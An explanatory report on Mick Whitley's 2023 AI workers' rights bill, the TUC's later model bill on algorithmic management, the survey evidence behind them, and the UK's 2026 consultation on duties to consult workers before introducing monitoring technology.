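# Trade union backing for Mick Whitley's AI workers' rights bill

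## Whitley's bill, its union backing and the TUC bill that followed

The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers' Rights) Bill was a proposal to regulate how British employers use AI in the workplace. Mick Whitley, then the Labour MP for Birkenhead, introduced it in the House of Commons on 17 May 2023, but it went no further, and its text was probably never published. Its ideas came mostly from the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation to which most large British trade unions belong. Eleven months later, the TUC published its own bill, the similarly named Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill. It has thirteen parts, and no government has introduced it.

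Both proposals deal with algorithmic management, the use of software to do or support a manager's work, such as hiring, allocating shifts, and rating or dismissing workers. By 2024 the TUC had spent four years on the subject, according to *The AI Bill project*, the background paper to its bill. Its size also gave it influence, as it counted 48 member unions with 5.5 million members in September 2023.

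### Whitley and the ten minute rule

Whitley came to Parliament from the union movement. He started as a shop steward at the Vauxhall car plant in Ellesmere Port and became its convenor, the senior steward there. According to Mace Magazine's *Mick Whitley*, he was then an organiser for the Transport and General Workers' Union and, after that union merged into Unite, Unite's regional secretary for the north-west. The Morning Star, a left-wing daily, gave the same Unite post when it reported his bid for the Birkenhead seat in 2019.

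Three weeks before introducing the bill, Whitley led a debate on AI and jobs in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. He opened with several paragraphs that ChatGPT had written. He criticised the government's AI white paper of March 2023, which set out five principles for the use of AI but gave them no statutory force and left existing regulators to apply them. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market Debate* (2023) records that he had brought copies of the TUC's 2021 manifesto, "Dignity at Work and the AI Revolution", for the MPs present. He told them that on 17 May he would introduce a bill that "builds on the TUC's important work", and he asked anyone interested in supporting it to speak to him afterwards.

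Whitley used the ten minute rule, which lets a backbench MP argue for a new bill in a speech of up to ten minutes. One opponent may then speak for as long before the House decides whether to allow the bill to be introduced. MPs value the rule mainly for its slot, straight after Question Time on a Tuesday or Wednesday. According to the Hansard Society's *What is a Ten Minute Rule Bill?* (2022), the MP hands the clerk a "dummy bill" and need never print a real one, although an unprinted bill cannot progress at second reading. Few of these bills become law, because the Commons rarely finds time for them after the day of the speech.

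Whitley's speech followed that pattern. He apologised for not having printed the bill in time and said a text would be available shortly. He called himself "realistic about its chances of becoming law" and hoped that it would at least start a conversation about protecting workers. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers’ Rights)* (2023), the official record, has him resting the bill on three principles:

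- everyone should be free from discrimination at work;
- workers have a right to a say in the big decisions that affect them;
- people have a right to understand how their data is being used at work.

The provisions he listed included a duty on employers to consult staff and unions before bringing in AI, changes to equality and data protection law, human review of high-risk decisions and a right to disconnect from work.

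Whitley's bill was narrower than his speech about it, in which he quoted government-commissioned research suggesting that AI could automate 7% of British jobs within five years and 30% within twenty. The bill covered people working alongside AI but offered nothing to those who might lose their jobs to it. Whitley conceded this in a Morning Star article the same day, *Workers need protection from expanding artificial intelligence*, which named universal basic income and lifelong training among the issues the bill did not address.

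No MP objected, so the House gave leave without a vote. Eleven other MPs, all Labour, put their names to the bill as presenters: Mike Amesbury, Richard Burgon, Ian Byrne, Kate Hollern, Kim Johnson, Rebecca Long Bailey, Andy McDonald, John McDonnell, Ian Mearns, Zarah Sultana and Jon Trickett. The lack of a vote is weak evidence of what the Commons thought, because an MP who expects a bill to fail has little reason to force a division. The eleven names are better evidence of support, but only within Labour.

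### How the bill lapsed, and whether it had a text

The House set second reading for Friday 24 November 2023, but the parliamentary session ended on 26 October, four weeks before that date. Prorogation, the ending of a session, stops almost all unfinished business, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament prorogued ahead of State Opening* (2023), and a bill from that session without Royal Assent could make no further progress. The Commons never debated Whitley's bill again or voted it down. Whitley had lost the Labour selection for Birkenhead in June 2023 and left the Commons in May 2024.

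The text Whitley promised was probably never published. Parliament's page for the bill, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers' Rights) Bill* (2023), shows no version of it. By contrast, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2023), the page for a different AI bill that the Conservative peer Lord Holmes introduced that November, lists a dated current version. Parallel Parliament puts Whitley's bill among those that never began their passage, for which a full text may not exist. Hansard does record an order to print "Bill 309", but the order does not prove that Whitley ever supplied a text.

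Any comparison with the TUC's bill therefore relies on Whitley's speech to the Commons, supplemented by his newspaper article. He told the Commons he was highlighting only some of the key provisions, so he may have planned to include rights he didn't mention there.

### What the unions' backing consisted of

There is strong evidence that unions supplied the ideas for Whitley's bill, but no evidence that they helped to draft it. Their public endorsement consists of a sentence in a trade magazine.

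Whitley told the Commons that the bill drew on the recommendations of the TUC manifesto, and he praised the research of the TUC's AI working group, a panel of union representatives. He credited the group again in a Morning Star article. The proposals in his speech are stronger evidence of the TUC's influence than his praise. The TUC's *Consultation response to AI White Paper* restated the manifesto demands in June 2023, and its list matches his speech almost item by item. Both call for sector-specific guidance on what counts as high-risk AI, with full input from unions and civil society. Both would have data protection law state that discriminatory processing is always unlawful. Both would amend the Employment Rights Act 1996 to protect workers from harm caused by inaccurate data. Both would also add equality audits to the data protection impact assessments that employers must carry out,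 and make employers publish those assessments. Whitley and the TUC are unlikely to have settled independently on proposals as specific as the same amendment to the 1996 Act.

In his speech, Whitley did not mention everything the TUC wanted. He left out "data reciprocity", a right for workers to collect and combine workplace data. He also left out the proposal to extend liability for discrimination to every firm in the chain that leads to an employer's use of an AI system.

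Whitley thanked the TUC for recommendations and research, but not for drafting the bill. Mary Towers, the TUC policy officer who leads the working group, discussed the bill in Computer Weekly's *Worker-focused AI Bill introduced by backbench MP Mick Whitley* (2023). The article describes the bill as still being drafted but does not identify who was drafting it. A remark from the following year suggests that the TUC was not involved in the drafting. When the TUC launched its own bill, the two barristers who wrote it told Computer Weekly that many commentators had called for control of AI at work but "none had previously done the heavy lifting necessary to draft the legislation". The barristers had an obvious reason to say this when launching their own work, but their client was the TUC, and the remark would have been strange if the TUC had helped produce a full draft for Whitley a year earlier.

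In the same 2023 interview, Towers said "we're definitely 100% supportive of the principles outlined" by Whitley, and singled out his proposals on consultation as particularly important. Her endorsement was of principles, and there were no published clauses to support. She was also a policy officer talking to a reporter, so her statement did not amount to the TUC's leadership adopting a bill. In its reply to the white paper a month later, the TUC made the same demands but did not mention that an MP had just brought them to the Commons.

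A search for a statement on the bill from Unite, Whitley's own union, found none, and general searches of the coverage found none from any other individual union. Prospect, GMB, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) or the shopworkers' union Usdaw may still have issued notices that the wider press did not report.

Unite did help Whitley in other ways in May 2023. TheyWorkForYou's *Changes to the Register of Members' Interests* shows that the union's north-west region paid for a local party newsletter worth £1,901.25 on 23 May and video production worth £700 on 26 May. Neither entry refers to the bill, and Unite had given him similar support since December 2019. Local branches of five unions, including Unite, had also endorsed his candidacy in 2019. This support was for Whitley as a politician and doesn't show what any union thought of his bill.

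The TUC acknowledged Whitley's bill most fully in a footnote to a 2024 paper, where it wrote that its own drafting project "was also inspired by" the bill, which it described as based on the TUC's manifesto. Influence therefore ran in both directions. How much Whitley influenced the TUC is hard to say, though the word "also" suggests the effect was modest. The TUC had wanted legislation since 2021, and in the paper's main text it gives the growing impact of algorithmic management as its reason for starting the project. Whitley's bill seems to have encouraged the TUC to do something it already meant to do.

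### How the TUC made its own bill

If this was a push, it took effect quickly. On 4 September 2023, the date given by The Canary, the TUC launched a taskforce to draft an "AI and Employment Bill". It planned to publish the bill early in 2024 and then lobby for it to become law. This time it was clear who would draft the bill. Robin Allen KC and Dee Masters, barristers at the AI Law Consultancy in Cloisters Chambers, did so with colleagues, having already written a legal report for the TUC on the gaps in existing law. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at the University of Cambridge provided the secretariat. The TUC describes the centre's role as administrative, but Cloisters suggests the centre was more closely involved, saying its barristers worked with both the TUC and the centre for a year to devise the bill.

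A special advisory committee commented on the drafts. Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, and Gina Neff, the Cambridge centre's executive director, co-chaired it. The committee met at Congress House, the TUC's London headquarters, on 21 September and 23 November 2023 and on 6 February 2024. Members received the latest draft before each meeting and could comment in writing. After each meeting, the lawyers revised the draft and recirculated it. The 21 unions in the TUC's working group received the same papers and could also send written comments. The lawyers finished the final draft on 20 February, the TUC's Executive Committee approved it for publication on 5 March, and the TUC published it on 18 April 2024.

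The TUC's bill is a complete piece of model legislation, with thirteen parts, four schedules and explanatory notes. In *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*, Allen and Masters define the terms on which the bill's duties depend. Workers could enforce its rights in an employment tribunal, where each side normally pays its own costs whatever the result. The bill specifies who holds each right, what triggers it and what defence an employer would have, whereas Whitley's speech shows only what he proposed.

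The advisory committee was broad, and its members were not necessarily supporters. It included techUK, the technology industry's trade association, and the CIPD, the professional body for human resources managers, along with academics and research institutes. Five unions had representatives: Prospect, Community, the CWU, Usdaw and GMB. The TUC's published list does not name Unite. The MPs named at the launch included the Conservative David Davis and Chris Stephens of the Scottish National Party, and Whitley himself had a seat.

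These members did not endorse the bill by taking part. The TUC states that the policy in the bill is its own and should not be attributed to the organisations on the committee unless they have explicitly said so. The TUC announced the membership in early September 2023, more than five months before a final text existed, so nobody could have joined because they agreed with that text. The members could comment, but the lawyers decided what to change, and the only recorded approval came from the TUC's own executive. The disclaimer matters most for techUK, because some of its member companies sell the kind of software that the bill would regulate.

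The union Prospect said in *TUC launches draft AI Bill to ensure worker voice on AI* (2024), published within a week of the launch, that it had contributed to the drafting through the committee. It also pointed out that the bill contained a right to disconnect, for which it had long campaigned.

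## What the TUC found about algorithmic management

The TUC based its case for legislation on four publications. In November 2020 it issued a report on workers' experience of AI, which Whitley later praised in the Commons. A legal report and the manifesto followed in March 2021, and a guide for union representatives in August 2022. Only the 2020 report contains new survey evidence. That report and later polls show fairly clearly that most workers dislike the idea of software making important decisions about them, but they are much weaker evidence of how often such software harms anyone.

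### What workers reported in 2020

The TUC's *Technology managing people* (2020) draws on two open online questionnaires and a poll. The TUC and its unions circulated the questionnaires between 14 July and 14 September 2020, and 940 workers and 118 union reps replied. Most of the workers belonged to a union, and a disproportionate number worked in education. The TUC warns that neither questionnaire is representative. It also commissioned the research firm BritainThinks to poll 2,133 workers in England and Wales between 31 July and 5 August, and it treats that poll as representative.

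In the open survey, 25% of those who answered the question had experienced technology making or informing decisions about holiday, 22% about absence and 14% about shifts. More serious uses were rarer, with 6% saying technology had played a part in starting a disciplinary process and 3% in ending or withdrawing work. The open survey often produced higher figures than the poll on similar questions. For example, 17% of its respondents reported automated scanning of their CVs, against 7% in the poll. People who had already come across such software may have been keener to answer the survey.

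Both surveys could also miss much of the software in use, because workers can only report what they know about. When the TUC asked workers whether AI tools might be in use at their workplace without their knowledge, 89% answered "yes" or "not sure". The TUC concluded that the technology was very likely far more widespread than its results suggested. That is plausible, but the 89% includes workers who were unsure, and their answers are not evidence that their employers use these tools.

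In the written answers, one worker said that software had triggered a sickness review without taking account of doctors' notes, and a union rep reported that software had selected staff for redundancy with no human involved. A CWU rep described call centres where an AI platform matched customers to staff. Some staff got more calls from customers who wanted to leave and others got more from customers who wanted upgrades, but all had to meet the same targets. The reps tried to find out how the algorithm worked but could not. These written accounts make the harms credible, but they give only one side of each dispute and can't show how often such disputes occur.

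In the BritainThinks poll, only 28% of workers were comfortable with technology making decisions about people at work, and 56% thought that new monitoring technology damages trust. Yet 54% were comfortable with the current level of monitoring at work, and 37% agreed that a benefit of monitoring was a fair record of what happens there. Three-quarters wanted the law to make employers consult workers, and reach agreement with them, before introducing new monitoring. According to Workplace Insight's *Rise of remote work monitoring technology to be investigated by taskforce*, only 31% said that employers consulted them about new technology.

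Prospect had found similar unease in a survey of more than 7,500 workers, published that February. In Prospect's *Union reveals that half of workers don’t know what data their boss* (2020), 48% lacked confidence that they knew which information about them their employer was gathering, and 34% lacked confidence in the employer to use it properly. The respondents were Prospect members, mostly in technology-intensive sectors, according to the union's research director, Andrew Pakes, in *How big data is now the front line in workers’ rights* (2020). The results may therefore not represent workers in general, despite the large sample.

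The TUC was still citing this survey six years later. *Make Work Pay*, the TUC's September 2026 reply to a government consultation of the same name, says the survey also found that more than 70% of respondents had "no confidence" in how employers involved them in decisions on technology. Prospect's 2020 announcement does not include that figure.

### How monitoring data becomes a decision

The TUC's *People-Powered Technology* (2022) explains the process behind these complaints. It is a guide for reps who negotiate with employers over algorithmic management. It breaks the process into stages, using the example of a driver:

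1. A device tracks the driver's location.
2. The system collects data on where the driver goes, at what times and for how many hours.
3. An algorithm processes the data, for example to analyse the driver's performance.
4. The system produces a rating, a nudge or a decision.

A rating goes to a manager, who takes it into account, so the decision is only partly automated. A nudge is a penalty or notification meant to change the worker's behaviour, such as an offer of higher rates for driving in a particular area. A fully automated decision involves no manager. For example, the system might cut off a driver's access to the platform that supplies the work.

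How easily a worker can challenge the result depends partly on the third stage. Some algorithms follow rules people have written, such as starting disciplinary action when a worker misses a productivity target. A worker can dispute such a rule once the employer discloses it. A machine learning system uses accumulated data to work towards a goal, and its behaviour can change over time, so even the employer may struggle to explain a particular result.

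Data protection law's specific safeguards on automated decisions apply only to those made without meaningful human involvement. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), its consultation paper on workplace monitoring, acknowledges that this boundary is easy to blur. If a manager merely approves whatever score the software produces, the decision may in practice be fully automated.

### Four gaps in the law and the manifesto's answers

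*Technology Managing People* (Allen and Masters, 2021) examined how well existing British law controlled these systems. Its four case studies, drawn from published research and the TUC's material rather than a new survey, covered job adverts that marginalised women, biometric scoring of applicants, productivity monitoring and flawed algorithms. The report reached 15 conclusions and made 17 recommendations.

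The barristers' verdict was more measured than the TUC's publicity, which announced "huge gaps" in the law. They found many significant gaps, but also wrote that current laws were "by no means completely ineffective". For example, unfair dismissal law protects employees who qualify for it from dismissal based on factual errors, whether or not software was involved.

The barristers grouped their conclusions under eight headings, which the TUC later condensed into four gaps. The TUC's manifesto, *Dignity at Work and the AI Revolution* (2021), has an answer to each.

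| Gap | What the barristers found | What the manifesto demanded |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Workers have no universal right to an explanation of an AI system, and no recognised right to a personal one. | A right to an explanation of high-risk systems, personalised on request, and a register of the systems in use |
| Discrimination | The Equality Act 2010 can cover biased algorithms, but workers struggle to use it without knowing how a system works or which firm introduced the bias. | A reversed burden of proof in claims about high-risk systems, and liability for every firm in the supply chain that failed to take reasonable steps |
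| Control of data | Employers may process data that is "necessary" for the employment contract or for their legitimate interests, and the law defines neither ground carefully. | Statutory guidance on both grounds, and a right for workers to collect and combine workplace data |
| Worker voice | No law requires collective bargaining over AI. | A statutory duty to consult unions about high-risk systems |

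Most of these demands depend on the term "high-risk". Allen and Masters used it for systems that have, or could have, legal or similarly significant effects on a worker. They adapted the wording from Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, but dropped its requirement that the decision be fully automated. Their definition therefore includes systems that produce ratings a manager relies on.

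The gaps also make one another worse. A rejected applicant who cannot find out how software scored her has little evidence to put before a tribunal. Reversing the burden of proof would require the employer to show that the system had not discriminated. Vague data rules also left workers unsure whether they could object to the processing of their data or refuse a fully automated decision, because when the barristers wrote, both rights depended on the employer's legal ground for the processing.

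Workers also had difficulty enforcing their rights because they could not bring UK GDPR claims in an employment tribunal, which is relatively cheap and accessible. This explains the demand, which Whitley took up, for a new right to go to a tribunal over harm from inaccurate data. Three other demands fall outside the four gaps: human review of high-risk decisions, a right to deal with a person when an employer makes such a decision, and a right to disconnect from work.

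All 17 of the barristers' recommendations reappear in the manifesto, many almost word for word. Since Whitley's proposals came from the manifesto and the same barristers drafted the TUC's bill, the agreement between these documents doesn't independently confirm the legal analysis. The academic lawyers Atkinson and Collins provide better support. They also judge existing rights ineffective, adding that workers face serious barriers to enforcing those rights, which often don't cover the people most affected.

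The public services union UNISON signed up to the manifesto, a clearer endorsement from an individual union than any found for Whitley's bill.

In 2021 the barristers recommended that the TUC seek amendments to existing laws rather than campaign for a wholly new AI Act. They argued that Parliament had little time for major bills, and that an Employment Bill the government had promised might carry the changes. Two years later, the TUC changed course and asked them to draft a separate bill.

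### What the polls show about public support

The TUC launched that bill with new polling. On 4 and 5 April 2024, YouGov surveyed 2,324 adults online and put the TUC's questions to the 1,451 who were in work. Of these, 69% thought employers should have to consult staff before introducing new technologies such as AI. Opposition to AI in decisions rose with the stakes for the worker, from 71% for performance management and bonus decisions to 77% for hiring and 86% for firing.

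These are large majorities, but only the 69% figure directly supports a measure in the TUC's bill. The bill would generally let employers use AI in hiring and firing, subject to safeguards such as risk assessment and human review. The poll doesn't show how many of the 86% would accept AI in dismissals on those terms and how many would want a ban, which the TUC never proposed.

A later TUC poll, conducted by Survation, found in July 2025 that 51% of people were concerned that AI and other new technologies could threaten their job or worsen their terms and conditions. Among those aged 25 to 34 the figure was 62%, according to HRreview's *Majority fear AI will threaten jobs, TUC poll finds*. Because the question combined job losses with worse conditions, the answers don't show how many people feared management by software. Half of respondents thought workers and unions should have an equal say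 with business over AI.

### How common workplace monitoring is

Estimates of how common monitoring has become since the pandemic range from 20% to 85%, according to the UK government. Its consultation paper attributes this range to differences in definitions, in the technologies and sectors covered, and in how aware people are of monitoring.

The figures depend heavily on who answers. The 85% appears to come from a survey in which employers admitted to monitoring staff. The 20% probably comes from Prospect's polling of technology workers, which found one in five under surveillance software, according to Computer Weekly's *Workers ‘deeply uncomfortable’ with digital surveillance at work*. Employers know about monitoring that workers may not have noticed or been told about. Both figures could also be accurate because an employer counts as monitoring even if it watches only a few of its staff,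 so the share of employers who monitor could be far higher than the share of workers monitored.

Estimates of how many workers are monitored also depend on how monitoring is defined. LabourList's *Surveillance isn’t new* (2022) reported that an Opinium poll for Prospect in November 2021 found about one worker in three was monitored. A month later, a BritainThinks poll of 2,209 workers for the TUC put the figure at 60%, according to the TUC's *Written Evidence by the Trades Union Congress (HRW0055)*. Monitoring can't have nearly doubled in a month, and the TUC's figure covered any form of monitoring in a worker's current or most recent job, according to ITPro's *Employee surveillance tech risks “spiralling out of control”, TUC warns*. Such a broad definition can include familiar equipment such as CCTV, which was the most common form of monitoring in the TUC's 2020 poll, at 25%.

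Claims that monitoring is growing have the same problems. The government's paper reports that one in three organisations monitored employees' digital activity in 2025, up from one in five employers in 2023. The 2025 figure comes from a survey of managers. The 2023 figure comes from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, whose respondents the paper elsewhere describes as people who "suspected" monitoring at their workplace. The comparison may therefore be between managers and workers, and does not establish a rise. The TUC has better evidence of growth because BritainThinks conducted both of its polls. They show monitoring rising from 53% of workers in 2020 to 60% in 2021, though that covers only about a year of the pandemic.

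Many monitoring systems use no AI and leave the analysis to people, so even a reliable figure for monitoring would not measure algorithmic management. The 2020 BritainThinks poll came closer with a question about ratings. In that poll, 18% of workers said customers or clients had rated them, but only 4% reported a rating generated automatically from data about them. The true figure may be higher, because some workers won't know how their employer produced a rating. None of these surveys measured how many ratings were wrong or how many decisions were unfair. Finding that out would require access to employers' systems and records. The register demanded in the manifesto would at least identify which systems to examine.

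## Consulting workers and unions before AI is introduced

When Whitley presented his bill, the TUC's Mary Towers singled out consultation as particularly important, and the TUC's polls suggest that most workers want a legal right to it. Whitley spent one sentence of his speech on the duty to consult, which takes up several pages of the TUC's own bill, with deadlines, election rules and a list of what an employer must disclose. Labour later promised a similar duty for surveillance technology, and in 2026 the government asked the public whether to create one.

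### Which uses of AI count

According to Hansard, Whitley would have had the Secretary of State define "high-risk" in sector-specific guidance. Ministers can tailor guidance to different industries and update it as the technology changes. But until the guidance was published, employers would not have known which of their systems the rules covered, and an unsympathetic minister could have defined the term narrowly. The duty to consult may have avoided this problem, because Whitley described it as applying before employers introduced AI and did not limit it to high-risk uses.

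The TUC bill requires consultation only for high-risk decisions, an approach the TUC likens to that of the European Union's AI Act, but the bill has its own definition of "high-risk". A decision is high-risk if it could have legal or similarly significant effects on the worker, employee or jobseeker concerned, the same test used in Allen and Masters' 2021 report. The bill applies when an AI system makes or supports an employer's decision about such a person. Allen and Masters took their definition of AI from the OECD, which describes it as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions.

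Employers could argue endlessly over "similarly significant", so the bill adds a presumption. Its Schedule 2 lists twelve kinds of decision that count as high-risk unless the employer proves otherwise. They include decisions on:

- recruitment and access to work;
- pay, benefits and other terms;
- working hours and the times of work;
- capability, discipline and dismissal;
- a person's performance, behaviour, health, union activity or movements, including through surveillance.

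The twelfth entry ends with "other acts or omissions consequential to employment", a catch-all that leaves few management decisions off the list.

The bill's explanatory notes give examples of what counts as high-risk. A supermarket system that sets shift times from footfall and the weather is high-risk, even though it uses no data about staff. A bottle factory's use of AI to decide how many bottles to make is not, because that isn't a decision about workers, provided it doesn't affect their shifts. Filtering data in a spreadsheet isn't high-risk either.

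The notes are less convincing on simple automation. They treat an absence system that automatically moves staff through disciplinary stages as high-risk. If that system only counts days off against a fixed limit, it probably doesn't "infer" anything, and an employer could argue that it isn't AI, even though workers can lose their jobs under a simple rule as easily as under a sophisticated one.

Ministers would also keep some control under the TUC bill. They could issue guidance on how an employer might rebut the presumption, and could amend the definition and Schedule 2 by order, with Parliament's approval. Whitley did not mention a need for such approval for his sector guidance.

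### What the TUC bill requires before launch

An employer could not start making high-risk decisions until it had completed a Workplace AI Risk Assessment (WAIRA). The assessment would describe the system, its purpose, its logic, the data it would use and its chain of suppliers, and explain how the employer would check its accuracy. It would also assess the risks to workers' rights under health and safety, human rights, equality and data protection law, and set out measures to eliminate those risks. An employer could omit anything that was not "reasonably practicable" to include, which could leave a large gap if software suppliers refused to disclose how their products work.

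The employer must repeat the assessment at least every 12 months. Later versions cover what has happened in practice: wrong decisions, effects on groups such as women or disabled people, decisions that human reviewers changed, and any harm. In one example from the notes, a warehouse uses software to flag unsafe behaviour. After a year, a manager checks 10% of the alerts against CCTV footage and records how many were false and whether the false alerts affected some groups more than others.

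Allen and Masters would also make the employer consult staff directly on the WAIRA. The employer would have to share it with affected workers and employees, listen to their concerns and discuss how to remove or change anything harmful. Those concerns can include wellbeing and the loss of human contact with the employer. The employer would have to take them into account at least a month before the decisions begin, and repeat the process every year.

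A separate duty to consult representatives covers only employees, so many casual and platform workers would be consulted directly but have nobody negotiating for them. Employers must start consulting representatives at least a month before launch and do so again every 12 months. They must also give the representatives most of the information in the WAIRA in writing and allow them access to the affected staff.

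If the employer recognises an independent union, meaning that it accepts the union as a bargaining partner, it must consult that union. Otherwise, the employer chooses whether to consult existing staff representatives, who must have authority from employees to speak on the matter, or new ones whom employees elect for the purpose. The election must be fair and, as far as practicable, secret. If employees don't elect anyone within a reasonable time, the employer must give the information to each of them individually. A union that isn't recognised therefore has no right to take part, even if it has many members, though those members could stand for election.

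### Why consultation is not a veto

The employer must consult representatives "with a view to reaching agreement". It has to genuinely try, but it can go ahead if they don't agree.

The explanatory notes trace the consultation clause to section 188A of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, which concerns consultation over collective redundancies. An employer planning these must consult representatives and try to reach agreement, but can still dismiss people afterwards. The TUC bill uses the same approach to choosing representatives and makes a similar allowance for "special circumstances" that make full compliance impracticable. Its main addition is that consultation must be repeated every year, since a scoring system, unlike a redundancy exercise, may run for years.

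If an employer failed to consult representatives, an employment tribunal could declare the breach and award compensation to the affected employees, but it could not block the system for that reason. For a missing WAIRA or a failure to consult staff directly, the tribunal could also recommend steps to put things right and could award more compensation if the employer culpably ignored them.

It is hard to judge how much any of this would deter a large company, because the draft gives the maximum award for these breaches as "£xx" and leaves ministers to fill in the figure. The draft also contains a wrong cross-reference. It creates the duty to consult representatives in a new section 198C, but its clause on complaints refers to sections 198A and 198B, which are already in the 1992 Act and deal with something else. A parliamentary drafter would presumably correct this.

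### The register and the right to data

The TUC bill would also make employers keep a register of the AI systems they use for high-risk decisions. Each entry would give the system's purpose, the dates of its use, the kinds of decision and data involved, and the date of any Workplace AI Risk Assessment (WAIRA). Employers would have to open the register to workers, employees and jobseekers, though not to the general public. Since a jobseeker is anyone actively looking for new work, many people outside the organisation could ask to see it. They could, for example, find out whether an employer uses software to screen CVs before they decide whether to apply.

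The TUC's clause would give a union the right to request the data about its members that an employer uses, or proposes to use, for AI decisions, going back up to 52 weeks. This idea was in the manifesto, but Whitley left it out of his speech. The employer would have two months to supply the data, anonymised unless the members agreed otherwise in writing. Individual members could opt out. The union could then check, for example, whether night staff receive lower scores than day staff.

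This right does not depend on the employer recognising the union, so it would help unions that the duty to consult leaves out. But it would be awkward for them to use, because an employer can't pick out members' data without knowing who the members are, and people in a workplace with no recognised union may have good reason to keep their membership private. The bill leaves the method of making a request to later regulations.

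### A warehouse firm prepares to launch

Suppose the TUC bill were in force, and a warehouse firm that recognises a union planned to introduce new software on 1 September. The software would score pickers, the staff who collect items for orders, and use the scores to allot shifts. Schedule 2 lists both performance assessment and working times, so the firm would struggle to show that these decisions were not high-risk. Its timetable would look like this:

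1. **June and July:** The firm completes the WAIRA, shares it with staff and discusses their concerns.
2. **By 1 August:** It has taken those concerns into account. It has also given the union the required information in writing and begun consulting it.
3. **August:** The firm and the union try to reach agreement.
4. **1 September:** The firm can launch the software, with or without agreement.
5. **By 1 December:** It enters the system in its register.
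6. **By the following 1 September:** It completes a new WAIRA and repeats both consultations.

The firm must deal with its staff's concerns at least a month before launch, but by then it only needs to have started talking to the union.

Consultation could lead the firm to adjust the score before launch. If the WAIRA showed that the score measured only items collected per hour, pickers might point out that anyone working among bulky goods would always score badly and lose the best shifts. The firm could still refuse to change the score, as long as it had considered the point and made a genuine attempt to agree.

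The union has a right to data, but would need to request it by 1 July to be sure of having it by launch. That is a month before the firm has to begin consulting the union. If there is no recognised union, the firm might also have to organise an election, and would need to start earlier.

Whitley's bill would have required employers to "meaningfully consult" employees and their unions before introducing AI. In his speech, he did not specify a minimum consultation period or what employers would have to disclose.

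### How the idea reached government

Labour's programme for employment rights, the Plan to Make Work Pay, included a promise similar to the TUC's clause. According to the UK government's later summary, employers would have to consult and negotiate before introducing surveillance technology, with the aim of reaching agreement with unions or, where there was no union, with elected staff representatives. Labour could put the promise into law after it won the July 2024 general election.

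In July 2025 the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones moved an amendment to the Employment Rights Bill that would have required employers to assess an AI system before using it in ways that might significantly affect recruitment, pay, access to work or health. He credited the TUC's bill and the work of the Institute for the Future of Work, a research organisation. His assessment, a "WAIRIA", was close to the TUC's WAIRA, but the amendment itself contained no duty to consult workers. In one respect it went further than the TUC's bill, since employers would have had to update the assessment whenever they substantially changed the system, as well as once a year.

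According to Parallel Parliament, the minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, replied that the government would consult on its proposals "in due course" and that the consultation would examine how best to make surveillance technology subject to negotiation with unions or employee representatives. Clement-Jones compared himself to someone "expecting a full meal" who gets "a rather light snack", complained that she had not acknowledged the TUC's work, and withdrew the amendment. Lord Holmes, the Conservative peer who had introduced his own AI bill in 2023, had tabled a series of AI amendments to the bill under debate. He objected that ministers kept rejecting such proposals because, they said, each bill was the wrong place for them.

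Two months later, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2025), Lord Leong restated the government's commitment to making workplace monitoring technologies "subject to consultation and negotiation". By the following summer, the government was asking whether to legislate at all.

### The 2026 consultation

The consultation ran from 8 July to 30 September 2026. The UK government set out three options, said it had no settled preference, and added that "no intervention remains a legitimate outcome" if the evidence did not show a clear problem.

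| Option | What the government would do | What would follow if an employer ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Statutory code of practice | Set standards for introducing and using monitoring technology, with guidance alongside | No claim for the breach alone. If a worker won another claim, such as unfair dismissal, a tribunal could raise compensation by up to 25%. |
| B. Legal duty | Pass an Act requiring employers to consult and negotiate before introducing the technology | A tribunal claim, with remedies probably aimed at the failure to consult rather than at the technology |
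| C. Guidance | Publish case studies, worked examples and toolkits | No new remedy |
| No action | Rely on existing law | No new remedy |

Only option B would deliver what Labour promised. Under a code, an employer that consulted no one would face no penalty unless a worker won a different claim against it. A code would help many platform workers less than others, because they are not employees and cannot claim unfair dismissal.

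Even so, the code may have been the early favourite. *Workplace Monitoring Technologies Consultation*, a briefing from the British Retail Consortium, an employers' body, says there were initial plans to present the code, option A, as the lead proposal. If so, the neutral wording of the published paper was a gain for the unions.

Option B resembles the TUC's duty to consult representatives. Like the TUC, the government cites redundancy law as a model and would let employers proceed without agreement. But the paper leaves most of the design open. In a light version, employers would provide information, invite comments and record how they had considered them, which is less than the TUC bill requires.

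Some of the answers the government offered respondents go further than the TUC bill. One would stop an employer from proceeding without agreement in specified high-risk cases, in effect a veto. Another would make an employer suspend a system until it had consulted properly. The government was only asking about these measures.

The two schemes would also cover different software. The government's would cover "workplace monitoring technologies", meaning digital tools that collect or analyse information about workers, or make decisions from it, whether or not they use AI. That would clearly include the absence system that only counts days off, but it might not include the supermarket system that sets shifts from footfall and the weather, which uses no information about workers even though it could affect their lives more.

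### The unions' reply and the employers' objections

The TUC replied on 28 September. It began by quoting Labour's promise in full, including the words "at a minimum", and argued that employers routinely introduce monitoring without consultation. The TUC said this harms workers' rights and dignity and makes the technology less effective, because workers lose trust in it and employers don't draw on what their staff know.

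The CWU made a similar economic argument in its own submission. According to CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (2026), the union gave examples from postal, telecoms, technology and financial services work, and said that monitoring costs employers money because it increases stress and sickness absence and makes staff less likely to stay.

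The government's paper sets out the main objections to a legal duty, including cost, especially for small firms without a human resources department. The TUC bill partly addresses this by taking effect two years after becoming law and letting ministers exempt firms with fewer than ten employees from the WAIRA, direct consultation and the register. The exemption doesn't cover consulting representatives, so a café with six staff might still have to arrange an election before using AI to plan its rota. The government also raises the possibility of a duty that applies only when enough workers ask for it. This would spare many small firms, but workers can't ask for consultation on software they don't know about.

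Employers may also fear delay, and the paper warns that lengthy negotiations could deter them from adopting useful technology. A time limit would help, though the paper leaves open whether it should be one, three or six months. The TUC bill sets a minimum of one month but no maximum. Supporters of a duty to consult reply that it saves time later by exposing faults and preventing disputes.

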